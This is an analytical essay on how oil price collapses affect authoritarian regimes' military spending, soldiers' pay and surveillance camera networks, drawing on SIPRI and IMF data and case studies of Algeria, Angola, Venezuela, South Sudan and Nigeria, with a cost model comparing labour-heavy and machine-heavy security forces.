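In *The Wrong Kind of Crisis*, Smith (2006) asks why oil booms and busts seldom end authoritarian regimes. He develops his explanation in *Hard Times in the Lands of Plenty* (2007) by comparing Indonesia with Iran. He argues that whether a regime survives a slump depends on the alliances and organizations its ruler built before and during the boom.

When General Suharto took over Indonesia in the mid-1960s, the country was nearly bankrupt and had little oil income, and he faced organized opponents. He could not have run the country by force alone, so he made allies among businessmen, officers and officials, and turned an organization called Golkar into a ruling party that reached into the villages. When the oil money came in the 1970s, he could channel it through these allies and the party.

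The shah of Iran began his own modernization program in the early 1960s with oil money already coming in and his main opponents beaten. He had little need to bargain with anyone, and he didn't create a mass party until 1975, four years before he lost power.

Suharto's response to cheap oil shows how such a structure could help a ruler survive unpopular measures. As prices slipped in the early 1980s, his government overhauled the tax system, froze wages, cut fuel subsidies and devalued the currency. After the crash, it opened the country to foreign investors. Many of these measures hurt people whose support he needed, yet he stayed in power until 1998. He also raised taxes without giving taxpayers a real vote, which is further evidence against the idea that losing rent soon leads to representation.

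Iran supports Smith's argument even more strongly, because one regime fell there when oil was expensive and another survived when it was cheap. When prices crashed, Ayatollah Khomeini's government was under American sanctions and at war with Iraq, whose planes were attacking Iranian tankers. Between 1976 and 1985, Iran's oil income fell by 42 percent while its tax income rose by 95 percent. Khomeini lacked the oil money to buy allies, so he gave merchants control of foundations that held confiscated property, and his followers built a party around the mosques. They also jailed and killed thousands of opponents. By the end of the decade the regime was stronger than at the start.

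Smith's explanation is persuasive for these two countries but hard to test across many. Scholars looking back at a regime that survived tend to find strong institutions in it, and Golkar looked formidable until Suharto fell during the Asian financial crisis. The explanation also leaves out foreign help. Besides their parties, Mubarak had American aid and Bongo had French troops to help them through the slump.

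Smith and Waldner argue that the small Gulf monarchies distort the global evidence. These monarchies are also the exporters that could most easily afford to wait out a slump, and including them makes oil regimes in general look more durable than Nigeria's or Congo's experience would suggest.

Some rulers survived by getting oil rent from other countries. In 1988, when its war with Iran ended, Iraq earned $11 billion from oil, half its 1980 revenue, and owed more than half of its foreign debt to Kuwait and Saudi Arabia. Debt was one of Saddam Hussein's main reasons for invading Kuwait two years later, and his army was still large and obedient enough to do it. He stayed in power, so a study of regime survival counts Iraq as a success despite the invasion.

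Oil stayed under $20 a barrel for only a few years, which may also have been too short a time to show how regimes respond to a lasting loss of oil money. Smith estimates that oil's protection takes about 11 years to disappear, close to the time Andersen and colleagues found in countries whose production was running down. In countries where production began to decline after 1980, democracy scores had risen by about 13 percentage points 15 years after peak production. Regimes may respond to a lasting loss over a decade or more, whatever its cause.

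If Smith is right about institutions, a ruler who replaced his supporters with machines could be taking a risk. Suharto's party and business alliances gave many people a reason to want the regime to continue even while it was cutting their incomes. Both were expensive to maintain, and in good years robots might have looked cheaper. But a ruler who spent the boom on machines would enter the next crash with fewer people who wanted the regime to continue, and he would still have to pay to maintain the machines.

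## What did the 2014 price collapse do to spending on coercion?

After the 2014 crash, most oil states cut military spending, but by much less than the oil price fell, and they covered the difference with savings and debt. The evidence on the 1986 crash is mostly about which rulers fell, but for 2014 there are also yearly figures on oil states' military spending and borrowing.

*Debt, oil price and military expenditure*, a chapter by Tian and Lopes da Silva in SIPRI's 2018 yearbook, compares 15 exporters. Between 2014 and 2017 the oil price fell by over 45 percent. Military spending, adjusted for inflation, fell by 16 percent on average, while government debt as a share of GDP rose by about 154 percent. The table combines these figures with Tian's data on the military's share of each government's budget.

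| Country | Change in military spending, 2014–17 | Military share of budget, 2014 and 2016 | Debt as share of GDP, 2014 and 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iran | +37% | 11%, 13% | 12%, 32% |
| Kuwait | +14% | 7.3%, 11% | 7.5%, 27% |
| Norway | +8.7% | 2.9%, 3.1% | 28%, 33% |
| Iraq | +4.7% | 9.4%, 7.0% | 32%, 64% |
| Algeria | +1.5% | 20%, 23% | 7.7%, 18% |
| Russia | −7.7% | 23%, 29% | 16%, 17% |
| Nigeria | −10% | 8.0%, 7.3% | 12%, 21% |
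| Mexico | −15% | 2.6%, 2.4% | 49%, 53% |
| Ecuador | −18% | 7.5%, 6.6% | 22%, 39% |
| Azerbaijan | −19% | 14%, 12% | 14%, 46% |
| Saudi Arabia | −19% | 35%, 28% | 1.6%, 17% |
| Kazakhstan | −20% | 6.4%, 4.2% | 49%, 56% |
| Venezuela | −51% | 6.3%, 5.5% | no data |
| Angola | −61% | 9.3%, 7.2% | 41%, 65% |
| South Sudan | −90% | 42%, 22% | 35%, 40% (2016) |

The 16 percent average gives South Sudan as much weight as Saudi Arabia. The 15 military budgets combined shrank by only about 11 percent, because the countries with the deepest cuts had small budgets to begin with.

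The average rise in debt is more misleading. Saudi Arabia's debt-to-GDP ratio rose by 989 percent, but only from 1.6 to 17 percent, which was still lower than Norway's. Without Saudi Arabia, the average rise is about 90 percent. On average, debt rose by about 14 percentage points of GDP. Some of that rise came from shrinking economies, since an unchanged debt is a larger share of a smaller GDP.

Tian and Lopes da Silva think security explains much of the difference between countries. Of the five that spent more, Algeria, Iran, Iraq and Kuwait were in or near armed conflicts, and Norway was worried about Russia. They argue that a government at war often can't cut its army and has to borrow instead. They report that debt grew by an average of 136 percent in the countries that spent more and 60 percent in those that spent less. But the second average leaves out Saudi Arabia. Including it raises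 that average to 163 percent, which is higher than in the countries that spent more.

Access to money seems to explain more of the difference between countries than war does. Algeria, Kuwait and Norway had savings. Iraq borrowed, including from the IMF, and Iran could sell more oil once most sanctions on it ended in January 2016. South Sudan had almost no savings and few willing lenders, and it made the deepest cut despite being in the middle of a civil war.

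The military's share of the budget fell in 10 of the 15 countries between 2014 and 2016. In six of those 10, the shares for health and education both rose. Angola, for example, raised health from 4.4 to 5.3 percent of its budget and education from 6.2 to 7.7 percent. One would not expect this from rulers who put their soldiers first, though the cuts may have fallen on weapons rather than pay.

### Why most cuts came late

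Governments set budgets once a year, so when the price fell in the second half of 2014, many exporters had little time to change their plans for 2015. Borrowing was also easy at first. According to Tian and Lopes da Silva, governments cut spending only in their 2016 budgets, after their debts had grown.

In October 2015, the IMF's *Regional Economic Outlook* estimated that the fall in oil prices would cost oil exporters in the Middle East and North Africa $360 billion in export revenue that year. But Bruno Versailles, who prepared that part of the report, said in E&E News that there had "not been that much impact as yet" (*Low oil prices threaten savings, economies of Middle East countries*).

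Some governments had to cut military spending soon after prices fell. SIPRI reported in 2016 that Venezuela had cut its military spending by 64 percent in 2015 and Angola by 42 percent. Bahrain, Chad, Oman and South Sudan also spent less that year. Saudi military spending rose by 5.7 percent, though SIPRI calculated that it would have fallen without an extra $5.3 billion for the war in Yemen. Azerbaijan spent more in 2015, then cut its spending by 36 percent in 2016.

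How long a government can wait depends on its reserve cover, the number of years for which it can fill the gap between spending and revenue:

reserve cover = (reserves + new borrowing) / (spending − revenue)

Here, reserves are the savings available at the start, new borrowing is the total that lenders will provide during the slump, and the gap covers one year.

Saudi Arabia had a large financial buffer, with about $650 billion in foreign reserves in October 2015, according to Quartz's *IMF*, a news article on the fund's forecasts. The Christian Science Monitor's *Saudi Arabia could run out of financial assets within five years* reports that the IMF expected a Saudi deficit of 21.6 percent of GDP that year, or about $141 billion. Reserves alone would cover deficits of that size for about 4.6 years (650/141), which matches the IMF's warning that the kingdom would run out in less than five.

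The kingdom could also borrow, and its debt rose by about 15 percent of GDP, or roughly $100 billion, between 2014 and 2017. Adding that $100 billion gives 750/141, or 5.3 years.

The money would last longer with a smaller deficit. Fortune (2015) reports that the actual deficit was 367 billion riyals, or $97.9 billion, and at that rate the same money would last 7.7 years. The government planned to cut spending by 14 percent in 2016 and shrink the deficit to 326 billion riyals, which would make the money last 8.6 years. It also planned new taxes, such as the VAT introduced in 2018.

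These calculations explain why forecasts about the same country differed so much. The two-year forecast that Daoud recalls would require Saudi Arabia to lose about $325 billion a year, half the size of its economy. But 7.7 years is probably too optimistic, because a government that runs out of reserves can no longer defend its currency or pay for imports. The IMF thought the buffers of Kuwait, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates would last more than 20 years, while those of Bahrain and Yemen would run out within two.

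South Sudan had almost no reserve cover. The IMF's *South Sudan 2016 Article IV Consultation* (2017) puts its reserves at $363 million in June 2014. Over the next twelve months the government spent 5.7 billion South Sudanese pounds more than it took in, or about $1.93 billion at the official exchange rate. Its net borrowing from commercial banks and foreign lenders was about $34 million. Together, the reserves and borrowing came to about $397 million, enough to cover the deficit for about eleven weeks. Dollars bought more than twice as many pounds on the black market, but even at that rate the money would have lasted less than half a year.

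The central bank lent the government 5.6 billion pounds, nearly the whole deficit. This was newly created money, so it doesn't count as cover. A government can pay soldiers with such money for a while, but it still needs dollars for ammunition and spare parts.

Imported weapons use up reserve cover faster than local wages do. Tian and Lopes da Silva note that debt rose steeply in Algeria, Kuwait and Saudi Arabia, which also imported many weapons between 2013 and 2017. They cite an older estimate that, without arms imports, developing countries' foreign debt would have been 20 to 30 percent lower in the 1970s.

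### Figures that disagree

Venezuela's military spending in 2014 was $11.7 billion in one SIPRI yearbook and $0.5 billion in the next. SIPRI adjusts each year's spending for inflation and then converts it to dollars at the exchange rate of a single base year. The two yearbooks use different base years, and Venezuela had several official exchange rates as well as a black market.

The percentage changes don't agree either, though a change of base year shouldn't affect them. Spending fell 80 percent between 2014 and 2016 by the first yearbook's figures, and 51 percent between 2014 and 2017 by the second's. If both were right, Venezuela would have more than doubled its real military spending in 2017, while its economy was collapsing. SIPRI probably revised its estimates of inflation or of the spending itself. Spending clearly fell, but these figures aren't a reliable measure of how much.

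The estimate of South Sudan's 2014 spending likewise drops from $1.4 billion in one yearbook to $0.57 billion in the next. These errors barely affect the average. Replacing Venezuela's 51 percent cut with an 80 percent cut moves the average cut for all 15 countries from 16 to 18 percent.

Tian and Lopes da Silva put the 2015 Saudi deficit at $367 billion. They almost certainly confused the currencies, because the official figure is 367 billion riyals and $367 billion would be more than half of Saudi GDP. Their figure for 2016, $98 billion, is the 2015 deficit in dollars, which suggests that their later figures are also off by a year. Tian's chapter also gives the military's share of the 2014 Saudi budget as 40 percent in the text but 35 percent in a table.

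Military budgets also exclude most police spending. In 2017, when Venezuela's military budget was far below its 2014 level, President Nicolás Maduro created a special national police unit known as FAES. UN investigators later accused it of killing many young men in poor neighborhoods.

Algeria's national police force of more than 200,000 is also outside the military budget, under the interior ministry. In October 2014, with oil still above $80 a barrel, riot police marched to the presidency in Algiers to protest over pay and working conditions, and the prime minister promised improvements. Interior ministry budgets would help show whether governments kept such promises during the slump, but no comparable set exists for the 15 countries.

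### Presidents who left and presidents who stayed

No army or rebel group seized power in any of the 15 countries between 2014 and 2017. Wright and colleagues estimate that most regimes survive even a severe fall in oil income, so three years without a seizure of power is weak evidence. The later history of individual countries is more useful.

Algeria protected its military budget better than the other countries whose leaders later fell or stepped down. The budget grew slightly while the country's foreign reserves shrank by more than half between 2014 and the end of 2018. From late 2017 the government also borrowed newly created money from the central bank. In February 2019, President Abdelaziz Bouteflika, who had rarely appeared in public since a stroke in 2013, announced that he would run for a fifth term. Huge crowds protested every week.

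Unlike in 1988, the army didn't shoot at protesters. Its chief of staff, Ahmed Gaïd Salah, called for a procedure to declare the president unfit for office, and Bouteflika resigned on April 2. The generals remained powerful, and a former prime minister, Abdelmadjid Tebboune, won a December election that many protesters boycotted.

There is no sign that unpaid wages played a part in this. Cheap oil may have made Algerians angrier, since the government had raised some taxes and had less to spend on jobs and housing. But the protests began over Bouteflika's bid for a fifth term, nearly five years after the price started to fall. He fell because his best-funded supporters decided he was no longer worth defending, and generals commanding an automated force could have made the same decision.

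Angola cut military spending much more deeply. Oil made up more than 95 percent of its exports, and between 2014 and 2017 the government cut total spending by 48 percent and military spending by 61 percent. Tian and Lopes da Silva think it had more freedom to do so than Saudi Arabia because its civil war had ended in 2002. The IMF (2017) estimated that the economy stopped growing in 2016 and that inflation reached 45 percent by the end of the year. A soldier on a fixed wage would have lost almost a third of his purchasing power that year.

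The government then loosened its budget again before the August 2017 election. According to the IMF (2018), it spent more and held the exchange rate fixed, which used up more of its savings. José Eduardo dos Santos, president since 1979, did not stand. His party won with a new candidate, João Lourenço, who had been defense minister during most of the military cuts. Within months, Lourenço dismissed dos Santos's daughter as head of the state oil company and his son as head of the sovereign wealth fund.

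The timing fits the idea that lost oil money weakened dos Santos by leaving him less to offer his allies. But he was in his mid-seventies and in poor health, and had announced in 2016 that he planned to leave politics. The army made no visible attempt to keep him in office or remove him. The Angolan case does show that a ruling party can cut military spending by more than half, in a country with many former fighters, and keep power. Peace and an organized party probably helped, as Benjamin Smith's account of Indonesia would suggest.

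Venezuela's government survived even though ordinary soldiers' wages came to buy very little, which is harder to explain if soldiers' pay decides whether a ruler survives. In 2016 the military budget rose by 158 percent in local currency but fell by 56 percent after adjusting for inflation. Wages soon lost most of their buying power, and in early 2019 more than a thousand members of the security forces crossed into Colombia. When the opposition leader Juan Guaidó called on the army to rise up that April, the head of the intelligence service changed sides, but the high command did not, and the attempt failed within a day.

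The generals had sources of income that inflation couldn't destroy. Colombia One's *Was Maduro Betrayed by His Own Ranks?* describes a network of lucrative posts that tied the high command to Maduro, much like the military-run mining and oil company of 2016. Privates, who had no such posts, mostly left one by one, which weakened the army without threatening the president.

Maduro's rule ended on January 3, 2026, more than eleven years after the oil price began to fall. CFR's *A Guide to Maduro’s Capture and Venezuela’s Uncertain Future* reports that the United States sent 150 aircraft to strike targets in and around Caracas while special forces and CIA operatives captured him and his wife. Garcia Cano, Toropin and Tucker (2026) report that Donald Trump then said the United States would "run" the country and tap its oil reserves.

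Colombia One argues that loyalty in the army had been eroding for months and that this helped the raid succeed. The claim rests largely on unnamed analysts, and a force with that much air power may not have needed much help. Cuba announced that 32 of its officers had died, so Maduro seems to have relied partly on foreigners for protection.

An analyst in *What happens next in Venezuela?* (Ma, 2026) thought that the regime's foundation was still in place. The vice president, Delcy Rodríguez, took over as acting president, so the regime outlasted its ruler, at least at first. Cheap oil had helped to impoverish the country, but so had mismanagement of the oil industry and, from 2019, American sanctions on oil exports. It is difficult to attribute the 2026 raid to the 2014 price crash.

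### South Sudan's unpaid soldiers

South Sudan comes closest to a test of what happens when a government cannot pay its forces. Oil provided about 90 percent of the government's revenue. The country lost even more from the price fall than other exporters did because it exported its oil through Sudan and, under a 2012 agreement, owed Sudan $24.10 a barrel whatever the price. When its oil sold for $97.80 a barrel, that left $73.70 before the oil companies took their share. When the price fell 65 percent to $34.70, the remainder fell 86 percent to $10.60.

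War, which had already closed some of the oil fields, made the loss of revenue worse. President Salva Kiir and his former vice president, Riek Machar, had been fighting since December 2013, six months before the price began to fall. The government's oil revenue after payments to Sudan dropped from $2.3 billion in the year to June 2014 to $0.5 billion two years later.

In March 2015, when Kiir was running out of money, he chose to promise his forces much higher pay. The government raised salaries by 200 to 300 percent, depending on grade, and the IMF estimates that about 70 percent of the wage bill went to the "armed and organized forces." That category also includes the police and prison guards, so it is a better measure of coercion than SIPRI's military budget.

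Inflation soon wiped out the raise. Prices in September 2016 were six and a half times as high as a year earlier, so a soldier's tripled pay bought less than half of what his old pay would have bought in September 2015. Many soldiers didn't get even the tripled pay. The state's spending on salaries only doubled between 2013/14 and 2015/16, and the IMF lists salaries among the government's unpaid bills. The government had also lost control of its payroll, which included "ghost workers" who drew salaries but did no work.

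Some armed men looted from civilians in place of wages. In March 2016 the UN human rights office reported that militias allied with the army fought on the understanding that they could take whatever they found, and it described large-scale rape and cattle theft. That July, after fighting broke out again in the capital, Juba, soldiers looted shops, aid warehouses and a residential compound used by foreigners.

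Kiir stayed in power, as Mobutu had after his unpaid troops looted Kinshasa. Machar fled the country after the July fighting. The missed wages can't have caused the war, which was already under way, and the split between the two leaders followed personal rivalry and ethnic loyalties. But the missed wages probably made the war crueler for civilians and harder to end, since men who lived by looting had little to gain from peace. The IMF recommended a program to disarm soldiers and give them another way to make a living, but the government couldn't afford it without foreign donors.

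Among these four countries, the two presidents who left office first had the armies with the fewest signs of missed pay. Four cases are too few for a rule, and poverty did not protect Maduro or Kiir. Still, the pattern makes sense, because a well-paid and organized army can remove a president when it chooses to, while hungry soldiers tend to desert or rob people. Missed pay endangers the population before the ruler, except when an outside enemy attacks, as Rwanda did in Zaire.

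### Do cheaper oil and weaker armies make wars bloodier?

Englund, Vincent and Kopchick (2023), in *The effect of crude oil price changes on civil conflict intensity*, look for a wider pattern in 67 countries that had civil conflicts between 1989 and 2019. They argue that an oil state spends less on its military when the oil price falls, and that more people then die in battle because the weaker army can't deter rebels. They assume that the oil price doesn't affect the rebels' motives, because capturing an oil field would make rebels richer at any price.

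Only eight of the 67 countries were oil states by the paper's definition, with oil worth at least 10 percent of GDP on average. In those eight, higher prices went with fewer battle deaths on three of the paper's four measures of price. Countries with little oil showed no such link, which makes it less likely that worldwide recessions caused both the cheap oil and the violence.

The size of the effect is hard to determine because the paper's two estimates conflict. In one, a $50 rise in the oil price goes with about 15 fewer battle deaths a year. In the other, a 10 percent rise goes with more than 100 fewer. If oil starts at $50, a $50 rise doubles the price, and the second estimate then implies about 1,200 fewer deaths, some 80 times the first. According to a note under the results, the price effect is for a $100 rise. If it is actually for a $1 rise, the two estimates roughly agree. But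 1,200 deaths is well above the average yearly toll of 703 in the whole dataset, so a few very bloody wars may account for much of the result.

The link between oil prices and military spending looks more robust. In the oil states, the previous year's oil price predicted military spending, but the current year's price did not. SIPRI found the same delay after 2014, which suggests that budgets in oil states generally respond slowly to price changes.

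The last link in the argument, from military spending to battle deaths, is the weakest. Across all the oil states, higher military spending was not associated with significantly fewer deaths. When Englund and colleagues separated conflicts with fewer than 500 battle deaths a year from larger ones, they found that higher spending was associated with fewer deaths only in the smaller conflicts. In those, a 25 percent increase in spending was associated with about 25 fewer deaths a year, an estimate that is significant only at the 10 percent level. Englund and colleagues suggest that in larger wars governments use extra money to attack, which raises the death toll.

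Battle deaths are also an unreliable measure of whether an army is failing. An army that runs away, as Mobutu's did in 1996 and 1997, suffers few battle deaths, as may one that has stopped patrolling for lack of fuel. The measure also leaves out attacks on civilians, which were a large part of what unpaid fighters did in South Sudan.

*Oil Price Shocks and Conflict Escalation*, a study of 132 countries between 1962 and 2009, finds that a rise in oil income made conflicts worse where the oil was on land but calmed them where it was offshore. This contradicts the assumption that rebels don't respond to the oil price. On land, rebels can steal oil from a pipeline or extort money from a company, whereas income from offshore platforms goes only to the government.

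If a fall in price has the opposite effect to a rise, cheap oil should weaken rebels in countries with onshore oil and weaken governments that rely on offshore oil. South Sudan's oil is onshore, yet its war continued through the slump. Most of Angola's oil is offshore, so its government should have been in more danger. It did lose most of its military budget, but the main rebel movement had laid down its arms in 2002 and become an opposition party, and only a small separatist group in Cabinda province was still fighting.

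## When money runs short, are wages or machines cut first?

Angola cut its military budget deeply after 2014, but the published totals don't show whether the government stopped buying aircraft or let soldiers' pay lose its value. Few oil states publish separate figures for pay and equipment. In IPS's *Oil Price Plunge Could Take a Bite from Arms Budgets*, Pieter Wezeman, who studies arms transfers at SIPRI, complained about the secrecy of Middle Eastern buyers.

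If governments stop buying and repairing equipment before they cut wages, a force made mostly of machines would be the first to decay in a crash. Whole-government budgets partly show which is cut first, because they separate investment from day-to-day spending. Three oil states also bought camera networks from abroad, and their experience shows what can happen to such equipment after the contract is signed.

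### What the Gulf monarchies cut

The IMF's *How Can Growth-Friendlier Expenditure-Based Fiscal Adjustment be Achieved in the GCC?* compares how the Gulf monarchies cut spending after each fall in the oil price. The table gives the total cut in each period and the share that came from capital spending, meaning roads, buildings and equipment that last for years. The rest came from current spending, which includes wages, subsidies, supplies and maintenance.

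| Country | Spending cut, 1980s | Share from capital | Spending cut, 2015–16 | Share from capital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kuwait | 29% | 91% | 10% | −24% |
| Oman | 22% | 60% | 15% | −21% |
| Qatar | 33% | 45% | 22% | −35% |
| Saudi Arabia | 41% | 75% | 19% | 127% |
| United Arab Emirates | 32% | 38% | 14% | 5% |

A negative share means investment rose. For every 100 dinars Kuwait saved in 2015–16, it cut current spending by 124 and raised investment by 24. Saudi Arabia cut investment by 127 riyals for every 100 it saved, while its current spending grew by 27.

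In the 1980s Gulf governments cut investment disproportionately. It made up about 36 percent of their spending before the price fell, but 60 percent of the cuts in the median country. Before the 2014 crash it was only 22 percent of spending, and the IMF suggests that governments cut less of it because there was less to cut. That can't be the whole explanation, since three of the five governments increased investment. Saudi Arabia was the only one of the five to rely mainly on investment cuts in both slumps.

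Governments can cut current spending without cutting wages. In 2015–16 most Gulf governments froze wages and hiring, raised fuel, water and electricity prices, and reduced transfers. Oman also trimmed allowances. A more detailed IMF breakdown of spending since 1990 shows that Gulf governments tended to cut purchases of goods and services but only slowed the growth of the wage bill.

Goods and services include maintenance contracts, software licenses and fuel. A machine can therefore lose out twice, because its replacement usually counts as investment and its upkeep as current spending, and governments have cut both more readily than basic pay. (Weapons themselves can appear under either heading, depending on which accounting rules a government follows.)

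Exporters outside the Gulf did much the same. Most looked for cuts in both current and investment spending, according to the IMF's *Oil Exporters Learn to Live with Cheaper Oil* (2016). Algeria froze hiring and cut investment (IMF, March 2016). A hiring freeze does not reduce the pay of policemen already on the payroll, but it hurts the young people who hoped to join them.

Saudi Arabia briefly went further in September 2016, when it canceled bonuses and reduced allowances for state employees. It restored them the following April, when oil still sold for about half its 2014 price, and gave soldiers at the front in Yemen two months' extra salary. Those who went unpaid were mostly foreign construction workers, whose employers were waiting for the government to pay its bills. In the spring of 2016 some of them set fire to buses in Mecca after months without wages.

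Purchases of foreign weapons respond to the oil price more slowly. Wezeman told IPS that Saudi arms imports peaked in the 1990s and then fell rapidly, partly because oil revenue was low. They rose after 2014, and by SIPRI's count the volume of weapons delivered to Saudi Arabia nearly tripled between 2009–13 and 2014–18. Fighter jets take years to build, so most of those delivered in a slump were ordered in the boom before it. Soldiers notice a missed payday at once, but a ruler who stops ordering machines may not notice any difference in his force for several years.

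### Abuja's cameras

Nigeria let its camera network stop working while oil prices were still high. In August 2010 it signed a $470 million contract with the Chinese company ZTE for a police communications system, including about 2,000 solar-powered cameras in Abuja and Lagos. The state-owned Export-Import Bank of China (China Eximbank) lent 85 percent of the price for 20 years at 2.5 percent interest, according to AidData's *China Eximbank provides $399.5 preferential buyer’s credit for Nigeria National Public Security*.

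The cameras had their own solar panels, but they depended on more than 670 base stations that needed diesel. The Nigerian newspaper BusinessDay reports that parts of the system operated between January and June 2013, but money for diesel ran short and the nationwide network had effectively shut down by early 2014. Oil cost more than $100 a barrel at the time. Nigerian Tribune's *Chinese loans* quotes a defender of the project who compared it to a new car that nobody had fueled.

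Other accounts put less of the blame on upkeep. At hearings in 2016, some witnesses blamed the government for refusing to fund and maintain the system, while others blamed slipshod work by ZTE (Morris 2016, *China’s ZTE Under Investigation in Nigerian Security Network Failure*). *Relics of a N76bn project*, an investigation by Nigerian reporters at ICIR, reports that Abuja's cameras never worked. If so, diesel alone would not have made them work. The reporters visited seven sites and found that thieves had taken cameras, cables, batteries and solar panels, even near army offices.

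In 2018 the government announced a plan to revive the network, and it later appointed a private company to repair and run it, according to Nigeria's Federal Ministry of Information. In October 2025 a legislator calling for another investigation said the cameras were still not working (allAfrica's *Nigeria*). The finance ministry has since disclosed that 6,035 of the 68,005 pieces of equipment due under the contract are unaccounted for, according to Nigeria Housing Market's *Federal Government Faces Transparency Questions Over $460m Abuja CCTV Contract*.

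The price crash therefore didn't shut the network down, though it can't have helped anyone who wanted to restart it. Abuja shows that a government may neglect its machines even when it has plenty of money. A finance ministry looking for savings will hear few complaints when a base station runs out of diesel and stops, whereas police who dislike their pay can march on the presidency, as Algeria's did in 2014.

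### Venezuela's cameras

Venezuela planned a much larger network. In 2013 its interior minister announced that the Chinese state company CEIEC would supply 30,000 cameras for 16 cities. The newspaper Diario La Voz gave the cost as about $1.06 billion, while *Watch the Watchers* (Azpúrua and Puyosa, 2026) gives $1.2 billion. The deal was one of 28 agreements that Venezuela signed with China that September. AidData could not establish the terms of any Chinese finance for it (*China to help install surveillance and assistance system in Venezuela*). *Is China exporting its surveillance state to Venezuela?* (Global Voices, 2021) reports that Venezuela paid CEIEC $1 billion and that the two sides never fully carried out the agreement.

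In June 2025 the commander of VEN911, the emergency service that runs the network, counted 3,920 working cameras, or 13 percent of the original plan. The oil price had collapsed the year after the contract, and the economy soon followed, but nobody has published a yearly count, so it is unclear whether the slump caused the shortfall. The other 26,000 cameras may have broken down for lack of parts, or workers may never have put them up.

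The network then grew quickly, even though Venezuela had become much poorer, and had about 7,000 cameras by December 2025. Los Teques, a city near Caracas, had gone from 20 cameras to 400 in three years. Azpúrua and Puyosa take this as a sign that the government puts surveillance ahead of social services in its budget.

It may only be a sign that cameras are cheap. Mexico News Daily's *Over 30,000 new street cameras will make CDMX the most monitored city* reports that Mexico City is spending $23 million on 30,400 cameras, or about $760 each. At that price, the 380 cameras Los Teques added would have cost less than $300,000. Venezuela's 2013 contract came to about $40,000 per camera, though it also covered command centers and the telecommunications to connect them.

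The government also made businesses bear part of the cost of its security, as shopkeepers had in Kinshasa, though the process was less violent. In November 2025 the interior minister, Diosdado Cabello, told mayors to press businesses to turn their security cameras toward the street. Chacao, a wealthy part of Caracas with an opposition mayor, has more than 300 cameras of its own. According to an Atlantic Council memo to the US Congress, national security forces can use them without a judge's permission.

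Even a network far smaller than planned was useful to the government. Cabello said in July 2025 that cameras had played a key role in identifying people who protested after the disputed election of July 2024. Surveillance still works when most of the cameras are missing, because protesters can't be sure which ones are on. A shortfall of seven-eighths therefore weakens a camera network less than it would weaken an army.

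### Angola's security centers

Angola began building its surveillance system during the slump. On August 15, 2017, while the military budget was near its low, President dos Santos laid the first stone of a public security center in Luanda, according to the technology site Menos Fios. Menos Fios later reported that a Chinese credit line was financing the project and that Luanda already had more than 700 cameras.

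The expansion continued in 2020, when the pandemic had pushed the oil price down again. The interior minister said the Luanda center gained 411 cameras in its first year (Ver Angola's *Integrated Center for Public Security highlights increase in video surveillance cameras*). A second center opened in Benguela that November, and the government planned 16 more so that every province would have one (Macauhub's *Another Chinese-built surveillance centre opens in Angola* (2020)).

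Five years later the first phase had reached only four provinces. Its director told reporters in April 2025 that the equipment in those centers already needed renewal, according to ANGOP's *Second phase of CISP includes updating of the entire system* (2025). He was speaking in Huíla province, where the emergency line had been out of service for six months.

By then Angola had borrowed more. China Eximbank agreed in 2021 to lend $79.7 million for a surveillance project, Club of Mozambique reports, and South Korea's export-import bank is financing more cameras in Luanda (ANGOP's *National Police signs agreement to strengthen security in Luanda* (2024)). Foreign loans let the government keep buying surveillance equipment even though it had cut the army's budget by more than half.

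None of these three networks ran well through a boom and then failed because oil prices fell, so they aren't evidence of how fast a crash would degrade a mature system. All three also relied on police to act on what the cameras recorded. The effect of a crash on a force in which machines do most of the work therefore has to be estimated with some arithmetic.

### Two forces on the same budget

Suppose two rulers each spend $2.0 billion a year on their forces, and a dollar costs 5 units of local currency. Force A is mostly soldiers. It pays 8 billion units a year in wages and owns $2 billion of machines. Force B pays 1.6 billion units a year in wages and owns $8.4 billion of machines.

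All the machines come from abroad. Running costs, such as power, parts and software, come to 8 percent of their value each year. Replacing those that wear out costs another 12 percent. In billions of dollars, the yearly cost of each force is

wages / exchange rate + (0.08 + 0.12) × value of machines

For A that is 8/5 + 0.20 × 2, and for B it is 1.6/5 + 0.20 × 8.4. Both equal 2.0.

Now the oil price crashes and the currency loses half its value, so that a dollar costs 10 units. If the ruler freezes wages in local currency, A's wage bill falls from $1.6 billion to $0.8 billion while its machines cost the same in dollars, so A now costs $1.2 billion. B spends little on wages, so it still costs $1.84 billion. Devaluation quietly cuts soldiers' pay, because the number on the payslip stays the same, but a foreign drone maker still charges the same price in dollars.

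The ruler can also stop replacing machines for a while. That cuts the cost of force A by only $0.24 billion, to $0.96 billion, but cuts the cost of force B by $1.01 billion, to $0.83 billion. B becomes cheaper than A only if he postpones more than five-sixths of the replacements.

The table adds two other cases. In one, the currency keeps its value. In the other, it loses half its value, but the ruler raises wages by 50 percent to protect his soldiers from inflation.

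| Yearly cost, in billions of dollars | Force A | Force B |
|---|---|---|
| Before the crash | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Currency halves, wages frozen | 1.20 | 1.84 |
| Currency halves, wages frozen, no replacement | 0.96 | 0.83 |
| Currency holds, wages frozen, no replacement | 1.76 | 0.99 |
| Currency halves, wages up 50%, no replacement | 1.36 | 0.91 |

If the crash halves the ruler's budget to $1.0 billion, B fits within it in all three cases without replacement. A fits only if the ruler devalues, freezes wages and stops buying machines.

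The Gulf monarchies are close to the case in which the currency holds, because they peg their currencies to the dollar or, in Kuwait's case, to a basket of currencies. They can't cut pay through devaluation, so a wage freeze saves them little unless prices are rising for some other reason. On these numbers, machines would help them more than they would help a ruler like Nigeria's Babangida, who let the naira fall, though the Gulf states with the largest buffers need the help least.

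The last case matters where soldiers might not accept a pay cut. If half of what a soldier buys is imported and those goods double in price, his cost of living rises by 50 percent and a frozen wage buys a third less. Making up that loss costs A $0.4 billion a year but B only $0.08 billion. A ruler with few people to pay can afford to be generous to them, as Mobutu was to his presidential division.

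### How long can replacement wait?

Soldiers need food every week of a slump, but a drone due for scrapping this year may fly for another year or two. Delaying replacement therefore saves money, but only for a while. If 12 percent of the remaining machines wear out each year and the ruler replaces none, B has about 68 percent of its fleet after three years and 60 percent after four, roughly the length of the slump that began in 1986. Rebuilding the fleet would then cost $3.4 billion, more than a year and a half of B's normal budget.

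Putting off spending on machines works best in a short crash. A ruler who expects prices to recover soon can let his fleet shrink and rebuild it later. If prices stay low, he may end up with neither the machines nor the soldiers they replaced, and training soldiers again would also take time and money.

Twelve percent may be too low for surveillance equipment. Angola's director thought the first centers needed renewal after five years, which implies replacing about 20 percent a year. At that rate, $2.0 billion would support only $6.0 billion of machines in Force B, and four years without replacement would leave about 41 percent of them. But much of the urgency in Angola came from better technology rather than worn-out cameras, and a ruler who only needs to recognize faces in a square can probably keep using an old camera for more than five years.

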